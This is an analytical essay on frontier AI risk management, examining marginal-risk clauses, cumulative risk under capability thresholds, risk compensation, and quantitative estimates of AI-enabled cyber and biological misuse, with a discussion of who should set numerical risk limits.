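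To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The signatory must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no other difference that would increase the risk. The signatory must allow for uncertainty in these comparisons.

A qualifying model can, for example, go without the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise calls for. OpenAI also uses the rule to decide when a Model Report needs no update after its six-monthly review. The rule differs from a marginal-risk clause because somebody has usually already judged the reference model's risk acceptable, whereas a competitor's release shows only that the competitor was willing to take the risk. The rule is weaker when the reference model predates the code, because such a model can serve as a reference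 without having been through the code's assessment.

The other comparison is in Commitment 6, on security, which exempts a model if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free. This baseline won't fall later because published weights will remain in circulation, unlike a service that a competitor might withdraw or improve.

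A developer that uses the exemption must still assess and mitigate systemic risks. The exemption can also be hard to apply, because one model can be worse than another overall but better at a particular dangerous task. A developer would need to compare the relevant capabilities, not just average scores, to be sure that theft would add little risk.

Neither rule allows a signatory to lower its safeguards against misuse because a competitor's are weak. The AI Office discussed this question on 17 July 2026, at the fourth meeting of its signatory taskforce. It emphasised that companies should use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, a short report by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

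The AI Office thus discouraged the clauses without banning them, but it's less clear what it would allow them to cover. The first CADE report describes companies that might advance their models' capabilities in response to competitors, which they could do while keeping all of their safeguards. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* instead describes companies that might change their safety approach.

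Digital Magazin, a German outlet, dates the AI Office's own report of the meeting to 3 August and describes stricter requirements. It says a company would have to document which competing model it was using as a reference and which checks it would still carry out, and that the AI Office could reject the evidence. CADE's reports don't mention these requirements, which may be Digital Magazin's reading of what "appropriate safeguards" would involve. Digital Magazin also notes that the AI Office had not presented a final method for deciding whether a competitor's model is less safe.

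### Ten small steps

A rule that compares each model with the last one can allow a large increase in risk without anyone breaking it. Suppose the developer in the biological case may release a model if its risk is no more than 10 per cent higher than its predecessor's. The developer starts with its filtered model, which adds 0.0004 attacks a year, and each release raises the risk by the full 10 per cent.

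| Releases after the first model | Risk compared with the first model | Added attacks a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 0.00044 |
| 5 | 1.6 times | 0.00064 |
| 9 | 2.4 times | 0.00094 |
| 10 | 2.6 times | 0.00104 |

Every release passes, although ten increases of 10% have multiplied the risk by about 2.6. Under the fixed limit of 0.001, the tenth would have failed. If two competitors alternated releases, each comparing its model with the other's latest, they would reach the same level of risk after five releases each, and both could truthfully report that none of their releases had raised the risk by more than 10%.

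Whether OpenAI's first condition prevents this depends on the baseline for overall risk, which the clause doesn't specify. If the baseline is the level before OpenAI's first adjustment, successive increases add up and at some point become "meaningful", but if it is reset before each adjustment, they never do. Appendix 2 of the EU code allows much less drift, because the margin on benchmark scores has to be negligible, but the accepted risk could still rise slightly with each comparison in a long chain.

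A developer can prevent small additions of risk from building up unchecked by measuring every release against the same starting point, or by setting a ceiling on total risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, notes that Anthropic's Risk Reports assess both overall and marginal risk. Readers can therefore see whether small additions are accumulating, but without a ceiling, accumulation doesn't automatically trigger any action.

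### Does one company's restraint lower the total risk?

The case for marginal-risk clauses is that a competitor's model can make a developer's safeguards less effective at preventing harm. If the developer has no competitors, its filters prevent 0.0036 attacks a year. Once a competitor offers an unfiltered model that is almost as good, attackers can use that instead, and the same filters prevent only 0.0004 attacks a year, a ninth as many. They still block just as many legitimate biologists. A developer that cares about total risk might reasonably put its effort elsewhere.

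This calculation assumes that every attacker will switch. If only half know about the competitor's model and can access it, the filters still prevent 0.002 attacks a year, which is five times as many as if all of them switched and twice the developer's annual limit. A company that wants to rely on a marginal-risk clause therefore needs evidence about what attackers would do, as well as evidence that a comparable model exists. Evidence about attackers is easier to find when the other model is free to download than when its owner checks customers' identities.

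The argument also works much better for misuse than for loss of control. An attacker needs only one good model, so a second adds little risk, whereas each additional model is another that could escape its developer's control. Suppose five companies each run a model with an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a loss-of-control disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 4.9 per cent, and a sixth such company would raise it to nearly 5.9 per cent. The newcomer adds almost the full risk of its own model, even though the other five are already running theirs. OpenAI's clause nevertheless covers all of the company's tracked categories, including AI self-improvement, where loss of control is a central concern.

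Anthropic justifies abandoning the unconditional pause by arguing that a careful company at the frontier makes the whole industry safer, so its absence would increase the risk from everybody else. This argument doesn't depend on attackers switching, and it could justify accepting some extra risk of losing control. But it is much harder to check than a claim about attackers, and any company that considers itself more responsible than its rivals could make it.

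Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that competition can also spread responsible practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy it. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. This is his own account of his company's influence, but even Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's old policy with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop their own frameworks.

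If Amodei is right, the argument also counts against marginal-risk clauses. The calculation about filters treats competitors' behaviour as fixed, but a company that keeps strong safeguards may lead others to adopt them. Likewise, a company that announces it will relax its safeguards when others do gives them less reason to improve. Amodei replies in part that a leading company has more of this influence, so falling behind harms safety as well as revenue. He still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

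Both companies with conditional pledges have since held models back. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was pacing its releases and had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security could keep up.

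These decisions weaken the claim that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone, although each company may have found slowing down easier because the other was doing it too. They don't restore the old pledge, because Anthropic can end its pause when it chooses, and holding back a release is a smaller sacrifice than stopping development. But Anthropic plans a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The policy could commit it to slow down even if its competitors don't.

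## How much total risk can a capability threshold allow?

A developer can add more risk each year even if it ignores its competitors, keeps all its safeguards and crosses no new threshold. One reason is that the total also depends on who uses the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points to the number, capacity and willingness of malicious users, and to how well society has prepared for them.

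### The same tier, twelve times the risk

The invented cyber tiers show how far the total can move. Tier 2 covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws under an expert's direction, and it requires filters. Suppose that criminal groups use such a model to attack hospitals. (All of the figures in the calculations below are invented too.) The added risk is then:

Added successful attacks a year = attempts a year × added chance of success from the model × share of attempts the safeguards miss

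If groups make 20 attempts a year, an unfiltered model adds 1 percentage point to each group's chance of success, and filters miss 5 per cent of attempts, the filtered model adds an average of 20 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one every 100 years.

The developer might then open the model to more customers, raising attempts to 60 a year. It might instead release a more capable successor that adds 4 percentage points rather than 1 but stays in Tier 2 because it still needs an expert's direction. The filters still miss 5 per cent in either case.

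| Change | Attempts a year | Added chance of success | Share missed | Added attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 1% | 5% | 0.01 (one every 100 years) |
| Wider access | 60 | 1% | 5% | 0.03 (one every 33 years) |
| More capable model, same tier | 20 | 4% | 5% | 0.04 (one every 25 years) |
| Both | 60 | 4% | 5% | 0.12 (one every 8 years) |

The developer follows its framework in every row, although the risk in the last row is twelve times the risk in the first. To bring the risk back to 0.01, the filters would have to stop about 99.58 per cent of attempts instead of 95 per cent.

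A capability threshold and a safeguard requirement can together limit the added risk per attempt, but the total also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose that a model enters Tier 3 once it adds 10 percentage points to an attempt's chance of success, and that Tier 2 filters may miss no more than 5 per cent of attempts. The added risk then stays below 0.5 percentage points per attempt, but the expected total could still approach 0.1 extra attacks a year with 20 attempts, 0.3 with 60 and 1 with 200. If the framework requires filters but sets no minimum standard for them, the limit per attempt rises to nearly 10 percentage points, because filters that stop almost nothing would satisfy the rule.

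The formula also leaves out damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides risk into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage per attack. Its tentative estimates, from nine models of cyberattacks, suggest that all four contribute to the extra risk from AI and that none is the main one. That is a reason not to treat the number of attempts as constant and track only what the AI model can do. If the more capable model in the table also doubled the damage from each attack, expected damage would be eight times the starting figure, or 24 times with wider access as well.

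Assuming a constant 5 per cent probably also overstates how well the filters work. With three times as many malicious users, it's more likely that one of them will find a way around the filters and share it.

Capability thresholds can also be too strict. Koessler and colleagues warn that this can happen because companies mostly consider whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and not how likely that harm is. If only two groups a year attempted an attack, the starting model would add 0.001 attacks a year, a tenth of the original figure, but the developer would still have to apply the same safeguards.

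### Several risks, several models, several developers

Suppose five developers each offer a model like the one in the first row, and the same 20 groups try all five. Each developer correctly calculates that its own model adds 0.01 attacks a year. But a group needs only one set of filters to fail. If the five sets fail independently, about 23 per cent of attempts will get past at least one set (1 − 0.95⁵), and the models together add about 0.045 attacks a year. This assumes that a second model gives a group no further help. If all five sets miss exactly the same attempts, the total stays at 0.01. The real total would probably be somewhere in between, because similar filters tend to have similar weaknesses.

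Every developer in this example has followed its own rule and done its arithmetic correctly. A limit of 0.01 for each model wouldn't prevent the problem either, since all five would meet it. To keep the total at 0.01 without relying on any overlap, somebody would have to limit each developer to a fifth of that, or 0.002. The filters could then miss only 1 per cent of attempts. Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation the Federal Aviation Administration, not each manufacturer, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. They list the accumulation of risk across the AI industry among their unsolved problems.

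The same thing can happen inside one company. A developer usually judges its cyber, biological and other risks separately, and Ziosi and colleagues find that criteria for accepting the combined risk are often missing or only implied. It isn't clear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues add that thresholds set without a common measure of risk may unintentionally allow much more danger in one area than in another.

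Rocket launches offer a precedent for a combined limit. US regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, to simplify licensing. The permitted total hardly changed, but an operator now has to add up the risks from all three hazards. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* suggests a similar risk "budget" for AI developers. A company that wants to improve its model's coding could allocate more of the budget to cyber risk, leaving less for other risks.

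A risk budget for the whole industry would be much harder to run. AIGI (2025), a governance research group at Oxford, considers it challenging to determine the overall risk from advanced AI and how much each system contributes. The EU's AI Office is unusually well placed to try, because it receives Model Reports from many developers. But the code lets developers express their estimates in words, and ratings such as "moderate" can't be added together to give a total.

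### What do developers do with safer models?

A more troubling possibility is that the safeguards themselves contribute to the extra users and capabilities, which this section has so far taken as given. A developer that has made its model safer may feel able to release it more widely or build a stronger one.

Suppose better filters halve the share of missed attempts from 5 to 2.5 per cent. If nothing else changes, the risk falls from 0.01 attacks a year to 0.005. If the developer then widens access and attempts rise from 20 to 30, the risk rises to 0.0075, which cancels half the gain. At 40 attempts the risk is back to 0.01, and at 60 it is 0.015, higher than before the filters improved. A risk threshold of 0.01 would also let the developer use up the gain, but unlike the Tier 2 rule, it would require the developer to stop widening access once attempts reached 40.

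Using the gain from better filters to relax restrictions can be reasonable. Hospitals' own security teams may be among the new customers, and a company that never relaxed its restrictions would have little reason to invest in filters. But under a capability threshold, the developer doesn't have to decide whether the extra benefit is worth the extra risk.

#### Evidence from roads and ice rinks

Economists call this behaviour risk compensation, and most of the data on it come from outside AI. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) summarises some of the best-known findings. In 1975 Sam Peltzman associated mandatory seat belts with more aggressive driving, which offset part of their benefit, and in 2004 Hagel and Meeuwisse linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to rougher play. Gerald Wilde went further and proposed that people return to a fixed level of risk whatever safety devices they have.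 This stronger claim is doubtful, since many later studies of car safety found little or no offset.

These findings are weak evidence about AI developers. A driver who speeds up risks injuring himself, while most of the harm from a misused model would fall on other people. Developers may therefore have been less cautious to begin with, so better safeguards would reduce their caution less. But a framework also creates restraint, which better safeguards can remove. If a company is withholding a model only because its filters aren't ready, it will release the model once they are.

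#### Evidence about AI

The work on AI is mostly theoretical. In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask whether breakthroughs in safety always lead to safer AI systems. In their model, companies can accept more risk in return for better performance. A breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but a company may respond by building a riskier, more capable system to beat its rivals. Modeling Cooperation, which helped build the app, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* that this competition can cancel the whole safety benefit. The group says total risk can even increase in the model, but calls this "highly unlikely to apply in practice". It says that in most activities, such as cycling with a helmet, riskier behaviour offsets only part of the safety benefit.

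The result depends on whether caution is holding companies back. If they already build the most capable systems they can afford, better safeguards can't lead them to build more capable ones, so nothing offsets the reduction in risk. Companies that hold back for safety can respond to better safeguards by building more capable systems, which can offset the reduction. Developers that follow their frameworks are holding back in this way, at least when a threshold delays a release, so the model gives some reason to expect an offset from them.

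Two other theoretical papers reach bleaker conclusions under particular assumptions. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, the creator of a general-purpose system and the specialists who adapt it. In the model, a weak minimum standard can make the final product less safe, while appropriate standards for both the creator and the specialists improve safety and performance. This result supports stronger, well-placed rules rather than no rules.

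*AI Safety* (2024) compares an AI system with a climber who keeps going up until she falls. Chalk improves her grip, so she falls from higher up and is hurt more. Likewise, if a safety measure only postpones the first serious failure until a system is more powerful, it would be better not to have the measure. The argument is valid if the measure cannot prevent the failure altogether and the developer never stops increasing the system's capability. These are demanding assumptions, and a limit on total risk would require the developer to stop at a certain level of capability.

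*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives reasons to expect more caution. People may adjust how they use an AI system to how safe it is, and failures can be very expensive. The 737 MAX crashes, for example, cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. But the first reason could also work against caution, because people who use an unsafe system less may also use a safer one more.

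Developers' conduct is at best suggestive evidence of how much total risk a capability threshold can allow. OpenAI planned to widen access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions with safeguards in place. Anthropic has released much stronger models than Opus 4 under broadly the same biological threshold, while its rating of the risk from known weapons has risen to "low".

None of this shows that better safeguards caused the expansion. Anthropic might have released equally strong models with weaker filters, in which case the filters made the world safer. Nobody seems to have measured what developers would have done without the better safeguards. The offset is therefore a plausible concern about AI, but the evidence that it occurs is weak and there is no good estimate of its size.

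### Can better thresholds close the gap?

The calculation doesn't depend on that evidence, since attempts can rise and models can improve for any reason. Defenders of capability thresholds can reply that a sensible developer would notice these changes and tighten its rules, for example by requiring better filters when it widens access or by lowering the point at which Tier 3 begins. This would work, but without a limit like the 0.01 used to calculate the 0.42 per cent figure, the developer would have to guess how much to tighten them.

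Narrower tiers would limit how much capability can raise the risk within a tier. If Tier 2 ended at an added chance of 2 percentage points, the risk with 60 attempts and the same filters couldn't exceed 0.06, half the figure in the last row of the table. But the tests must be precise enough to distinguish adjacent tiers. Tiers five points wide would have been useless with the eleven-point safety margin in the earlier example. Tiers based only on capability also don't account for the number of attempts, however narrow they are. AIGI recommends that risk tiers also take account of users' abilities and the wider environment.

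Restricting access limits attempts at misuse more directly. A framework could allow only vetted security teams to use a Tier 2 model, and capping the number of customers would then roughly cap misuse. Google DeepMind's reviewers can already consider both access and past misuse, but then their judgement, rather than the capability threshold, limits the total risk.

The EU code gives a developer several occasions to make that judgement. Its safety chapter (Samwald et al.) lists user access and the computing power available to a running model among the possible trigger points for new tests. A signatory must also check, at least once a year after release and sooner if a model's risks have changed materially, whether its framework suits the expected use of its models over the next 12 months. A developer that expected attempts to triple could hardly leave that out of an honest review.

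The code's safety margin and its requirement to justify overall risk go further still. But in the calculation, a margin would have to absorb a twelvefold increase, and Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave margins out of their decisions. The overall judgement covers the different risks "stemming from the model", so a model whose cyber and biological risks are each tolerable but too high together should fail it. Signatories don't have to include the risks from competitors' models in that judgement.

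A risk threshold has some of the same weaknesses. If a developer estimates 20 attempts a year and the true number is 60, it will report 0.01 added attacks and cause 0.03. If the limit applies to each model separately, a company with four models can add 0.04, and it could divide one product into several models to raise its total allowance. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. But the estimate of 20 attempts is written down, so a government with intelligence about criminal groups could correct it, whereas a capability threshold contains no such figure.

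## Could developers state a risk level in numbers?

A developer that publishes no numerical risk level may be unable to work one out, unwilling to commit to one, or right to wait for better methods. A numerical rule needs an estimate of the risk that a model adds and a limit on that risk. Weak evidence is a better excuse for a missing estimate than for a missing limit, because a developer can decide how much risk is too much before it knows how much its models add.

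### From a benchmark score to a probability

Risk modellers begin with one specific scenario and split it into steps. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, chose a criminal group that sends targeted phishing messages to a company in the S&P 500, gets into its systems, installs malware, and then steals data or money or collects a ransom. The expected damage is the product of six factors:

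Expected damage a year = groups × attempts per group × chance of getting in × chance that the malware works × chance of reaching the goal × damage per successful attack

Modellers can base some of these factors on past attacks. It is harder to estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a particular AI model, because a score on a hacking test isn't the probability of anything happening to a real company.

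The pilot study tried to bridge this gap for the malware step. Professional forecasters had already put the criminals' chance of success without AI at 25 per cent. Cybersecurity experts then considered five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, at a two-hour online workshop. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve these tasks. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with an AI model that could solve that task but none harder. They then compared and discussed their answers and gave revised estimates.

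| AI model available to the group | Chance that the malware step succeeds | Expected damage, if no other factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | Baseline |
| A leading model of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 | 30–35% | 1.2 to 1.4 times the baseline |
| A model that solves even the hardest tasks | 40–65% | 1.6 to 2.6 times the baseline |

The last column follows from the formula, since increasing one factor by a fifth increases the product by a fifth.

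The estimates are rough. Only seven experts answered every question, the researchers discarded two experts' answers because those experts had misread the question, and the rest disagreed widely. The method also can't distinguish a model that barely solves the whole benchmark from a much stronger one. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows that this limit matters in practice.

Murray and colleagues also asked the experts to assume that the attackers could use all of the model's abilities. The figures therefore describe inherent risk, and a developer would still have to estimate how often attackers get past its safeguards.

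### Nine models of cyberattack

The pilot came from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. In December 2025 a larger group it led published *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which models nine complete scenarios, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and estimates the expected economic loss per year for each.

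The group first estimated the risk in a world without useful AI, drawing on past incidents and on data from governments, police and security firms. It split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics. It then estimated how AI would change each factor, based on scores on Cybench and on BountyBench, which tests models on 40 real software flaws.

Nine human experts made these estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. Each expert had to give and explain 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. This kind of exercise takes weeks or months, so for the other scenarios the group used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five imaginary experts. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

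For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values, to show how unsure they were. Their answers are then combined using a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible losses instead of one figure.

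The uncertainty grows as more factors are multiplied together. If four factors are each uncertain by a factor of two either way, and their errors are unrelated, the product is uncertain by a factor of about four. If all the errors are in the same direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 16. Taking all the values in a draw from one expert helps preserve correlations between errors, because an expert who overestimates one factor may overestimate the others too.

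#### What the models found

With the best AI of autumn 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate for email fraud by amateurs rose by the largest proportion, because the simulated experts thought AI already helped with researching victims and writing personalised messages.

The estimated risk fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but the fall is partly an artefact. The baseline ranges had long upper tails, which raise the average. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges that cut off these tails, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

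A comparison on the small-business scenario is more worrying, because human experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated ones did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups differed by only 6 per cent on average when they estimated probabilities, such as the chance of completing a step. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack.

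This pattern shows which evidence is missing. Criminals don't publish their failures, and victims often conceal attacks to protect their reputations. Developers and governments can fill some of these gaps more easily than outside researchers, because developers can see attempts to misuse their models and governments have intelligence about criminal groups.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. It includes them so that critics can find the particular factor they disagree with, which is an advantage over a rating such as "low".

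### What a laboratory trial can settle

A trial can replace guesswork with a measurement, but usually for only one factor. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with the laboratory work involved in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the rest could use only the internet.

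The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The trial measured uplift from AI models running without safety classifiers.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Too few people succeeded to tell whether AI helped. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. By a standard calculation, raising that chance to 80 per cent would require more than 600 people.

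Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks, which also included handling small volumes of liquid and measuring genetic material. Using a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect of AI may therefore be anywhere from reducing the success rate by about a quarter to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

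The uncertainty is even greater in a risk calculation than in those ratios, because uplift is the added chance of success. If the same ratios held for a whole attack, the model would add no risk at the lower end. It would raise the attacker's original chance of success by 42 per cent at the central estimate and by 162 per cent, nearly four times as much, at the upper end.

Other results favour AI more clearly. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked, and 69 per cent of it succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

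Risk models depend heavily on expert judgement, which the trial also tested. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the internet group would finish. The AI group's actual rate was less than a fifth of the forecast. The experts also overestimated the internet group's rate, but the results don't rule out their view that AI would roughly double the success rate. A developer that relied on their predictions would have greatly overstated how many novices succeed.

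The trial also does not prove that AI adds little risk. Hong and colleagues caution against treating its result as a worst case, since later models are stronger and novices may become better at using them. The trial ended in August 2025. When its results appeared the following February, Anthropic's best model was Claude Opus 4.6, which is newer than any model in the trial. However, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which real attackers would have to obtain themselves.

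Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum funded the trial, and the Forum's members have an interest in the result. Both funders had a representative on the advisory board and advised on the design, but neither had authority over it. The researchers also registered their main analysis in advance and assessed samples without knowing which group each sample came from, so the funding is a minor concern.

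### Where could the limit go?

In their recommendations on intolerable risk, Raman and colleagues leave the numbers for others to fill in. One of their examples describes AI that speeds up machine-learning research by "y%", with "a corresponding z% increase in the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios". For CBRN weapons, they would set the threshold at a model that is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than existing sources, such as scientific papers and manuals. They define "substantial" as more than detectable, which makes this a strict threshold for capability but does not specify a level of risk.

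They come closest to giving a figure for open-weight models, where they suggest a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert. They also think some thresholds should be set without counting on safeguards, because users can get round them, and that no benefit justifies an intolerable risk. Anthropic, by contrast, weighs a model's remaining risk against its benefits.

Koessler and colleagues also write X and Y where the numbers would go, but they describe how regulators in other industries chose theirs. Some looked at the risks that people accept in ordinary life, such as driving. Most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, and a few, notably in shipping, weighed costs against benefits. Many regulators have settled on one in a million a year for the risk of death to an individual. Limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people vary far more:

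| Limit for an accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in a billion a year | 1 in 100 billion a year |

These limits differ by a factor of 100,000, far more than the tenfold disagreement between SaferAI's human and simulated experts. The invented developer's filtered model would add 0.0004 attacks a year, which is four times the British "unacceptable" level and 400,000 times the Swiss one. If a developer borrowed one of these limits, its choice of limit could matter much more than the errors in its estimate.

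But a developer couldn't simply copy either figure, because each applies to a particular activity with its own benefits. It would also have to state the period, places and kinds of harm its limit covers. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might fit the business year, but note that it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. They think the limit may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, since companies offer their models globally. A limit can reasonably be higher if it covers more kinds of harm.

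### Would a number mislead?

The main objection to stating a risk level in numbers is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues consider this the key argument against risk thresholds, although they favour using them. There have been few incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare, and researchers don't fully understand why AI systems fail. Ziosi and colleagues add that AI changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form. A figure such as "0.04 per cent a year" could make a guess look more reliable than it is.

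Giving a range avoids much of this false precision, and even a wide range can be enough for a decision if it lies well away from the limit. If a model's estimated risk is 400 times the limit, the estimate is good enough to reject the model even if it could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. A range that includes the limit is much less useful.

For such cases, Raman and colleagues suggest that a developer decide whether the average estimate or the upper end of the range must fall below the threshold. Suppose a developer won't release a model that more than doubles a novice's chance of success at a typical laboratory task. On the trial's figures, mid-2025 models would pass if the developer used the central estimate of 1.4 and fail if it used the upper end of 2.62. Raman and colleagues would then want a larger study to narrow the range. Koessler and colleagues would treat the number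 as only one input to the decision, for instance by requiring the developer to notify its board or a regulator when an estimate exceeds the limit.

Some risks are easier to quantify than others. Cyberattacks are common enough to provide some data, but loss of control over advanced AI has no precedent to use as a baseline. Raman and colleagues warn that a company that relies only on probabilistic methods may focus on the risks it can quantify and neglect the rest. This is a good reason to keep capability thresholds alongside risk thresholds, but a weak argument against stating cyber risk in numbers.

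#### Manipulation and legal exposure

Companies may also deliberately underestimate risks to stay below a limit, and the uncertainty in the estimates makes this hard to detect. Koessler and colleagues propose that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use outside assessors. Separate assessors could each estimate one stage of a biological attack, such as acquiring the agent or releasing it, which would make it harder for any one of them to skew the overall estimate.

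After an attack, the victims' lawyers could also cite a published limit in court as evidence that the company had accepted a one in 10,000 chance of such an attack. How much this influences developers is unknown. But a company that never estimated the risk might look careless in court, and a signatory of the EU code can give the figure to the AI Office in confidence.

A related objection is that developers can't foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose technology and shouldn't have to answer for all of it. Koessler and colleagues accept the concern and compare it to the rule in tort and criminal law that causing harm isn't enough to make someone liable. They propose applying the limit only to certain effects. They think the case for a limit is strongest where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no other company between the developer and the user could be held accountable.

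#### What a number adds

One argument for numbers is that they let a developer compare risks. If it expresses its cyber and biological risks in the same unit, it can see which one deserves more of its safety budget. Koessler and colleagues concede that estimates alone would provide this benefit, even if the developer set no limit on risk. A common unit also hides differences between kinds of harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* expresses all harm in dollars, although an attack on critical infrastructure could also kill people.

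The separate purpose of the limit is to ensure that somebody acts on the estimate and to expose the value judgement behind a release. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that, by releasing a model, accepts an extra 0.01 per cent risk that somebody acquires a biological weapon. The company accepts that risk whether or not it writes the figure down. Choosing a figure forces it to face hard questions that the release raises anyway, such as how cautious to be when the evidence is poor and how much weight to give future generations.

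### Why have developers not published a limit?

Inability was a fair explanation for the lack of numbers when companies wrote their early frameworks in 2023 and 2024, before SaferAI's cyber models and the laboratory trial existed. It is less convincing now that a few researchers and nine outside experts have produced a full, if rough, estimate for a ransomware scenario. A large developer has the resources to do the same with better data. In its summary for regulators, OpenAI claims that it already compares risk estimates with "acceptable risk levels", but it publishes neither the estimates nor the levels.

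Developers can reasonably defend deciding mainly by capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues recommend this for now, and SaferAI's warning about its own figures supports it. But developers have followed only the practical half of that advice, and have not published the risk thresholds that would justify it.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether unwillingness explains the rest, because a company that fears lawsuits and one that doubts its estimates would publish the same thing. The two companies might respond differently to a confidential request from the AI Office, since confidentiality would reduce the risk of embarrassment but would not improve the estimate.

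### Who should choose the level?

Companies can also argue that they shouldn't state a risk level because nobody has authorized them to decide how much danger the public should bear. Most of the people at risk from a biological attack are neither their customers nor their shareholders. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators are the most legitimate choice to make that decision, and note that the process can include public consultation, as the American nuclear regulator's did.

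Raman and colleagues also oppose leaving the decision to industry. They cite a survey in which between 51 and 78 per cent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. In their scheme, governments would decide how much harm of each kind is acceptable, with advice from researchers, civil society and affected communities, and developers would have to show that their models stay within those limits. They add that countries may reasonably set different limits, because damage a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic in a poorer one.

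A regulator would need considerable expertise to enforce a numerical limit, and might have to make its own estimates to check a company's. Martino Lena reasonably doubts whether the EU's AI Office could set a standard while the technology moves so fast. But this concern applies more strongly to detailed rules about safeguards than to a limit on harm. A limit of one in a million a year would mean the same in 2030 as in 2026, even if the safeguards needed to meet it had changed completely.

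Companies accept some level of risk with every release, so even without a mandate, they have to decide how much is acceptable until a regulator sets a limit. Koessler and colleagues therefore encourage them to start experimenting with risk thresholds now. A company could publish a provisional limit, explain how it chose the figure, and say that a regulator's limit would replace it. The regulator would then have a specific proposal to accept, tighten or reject.
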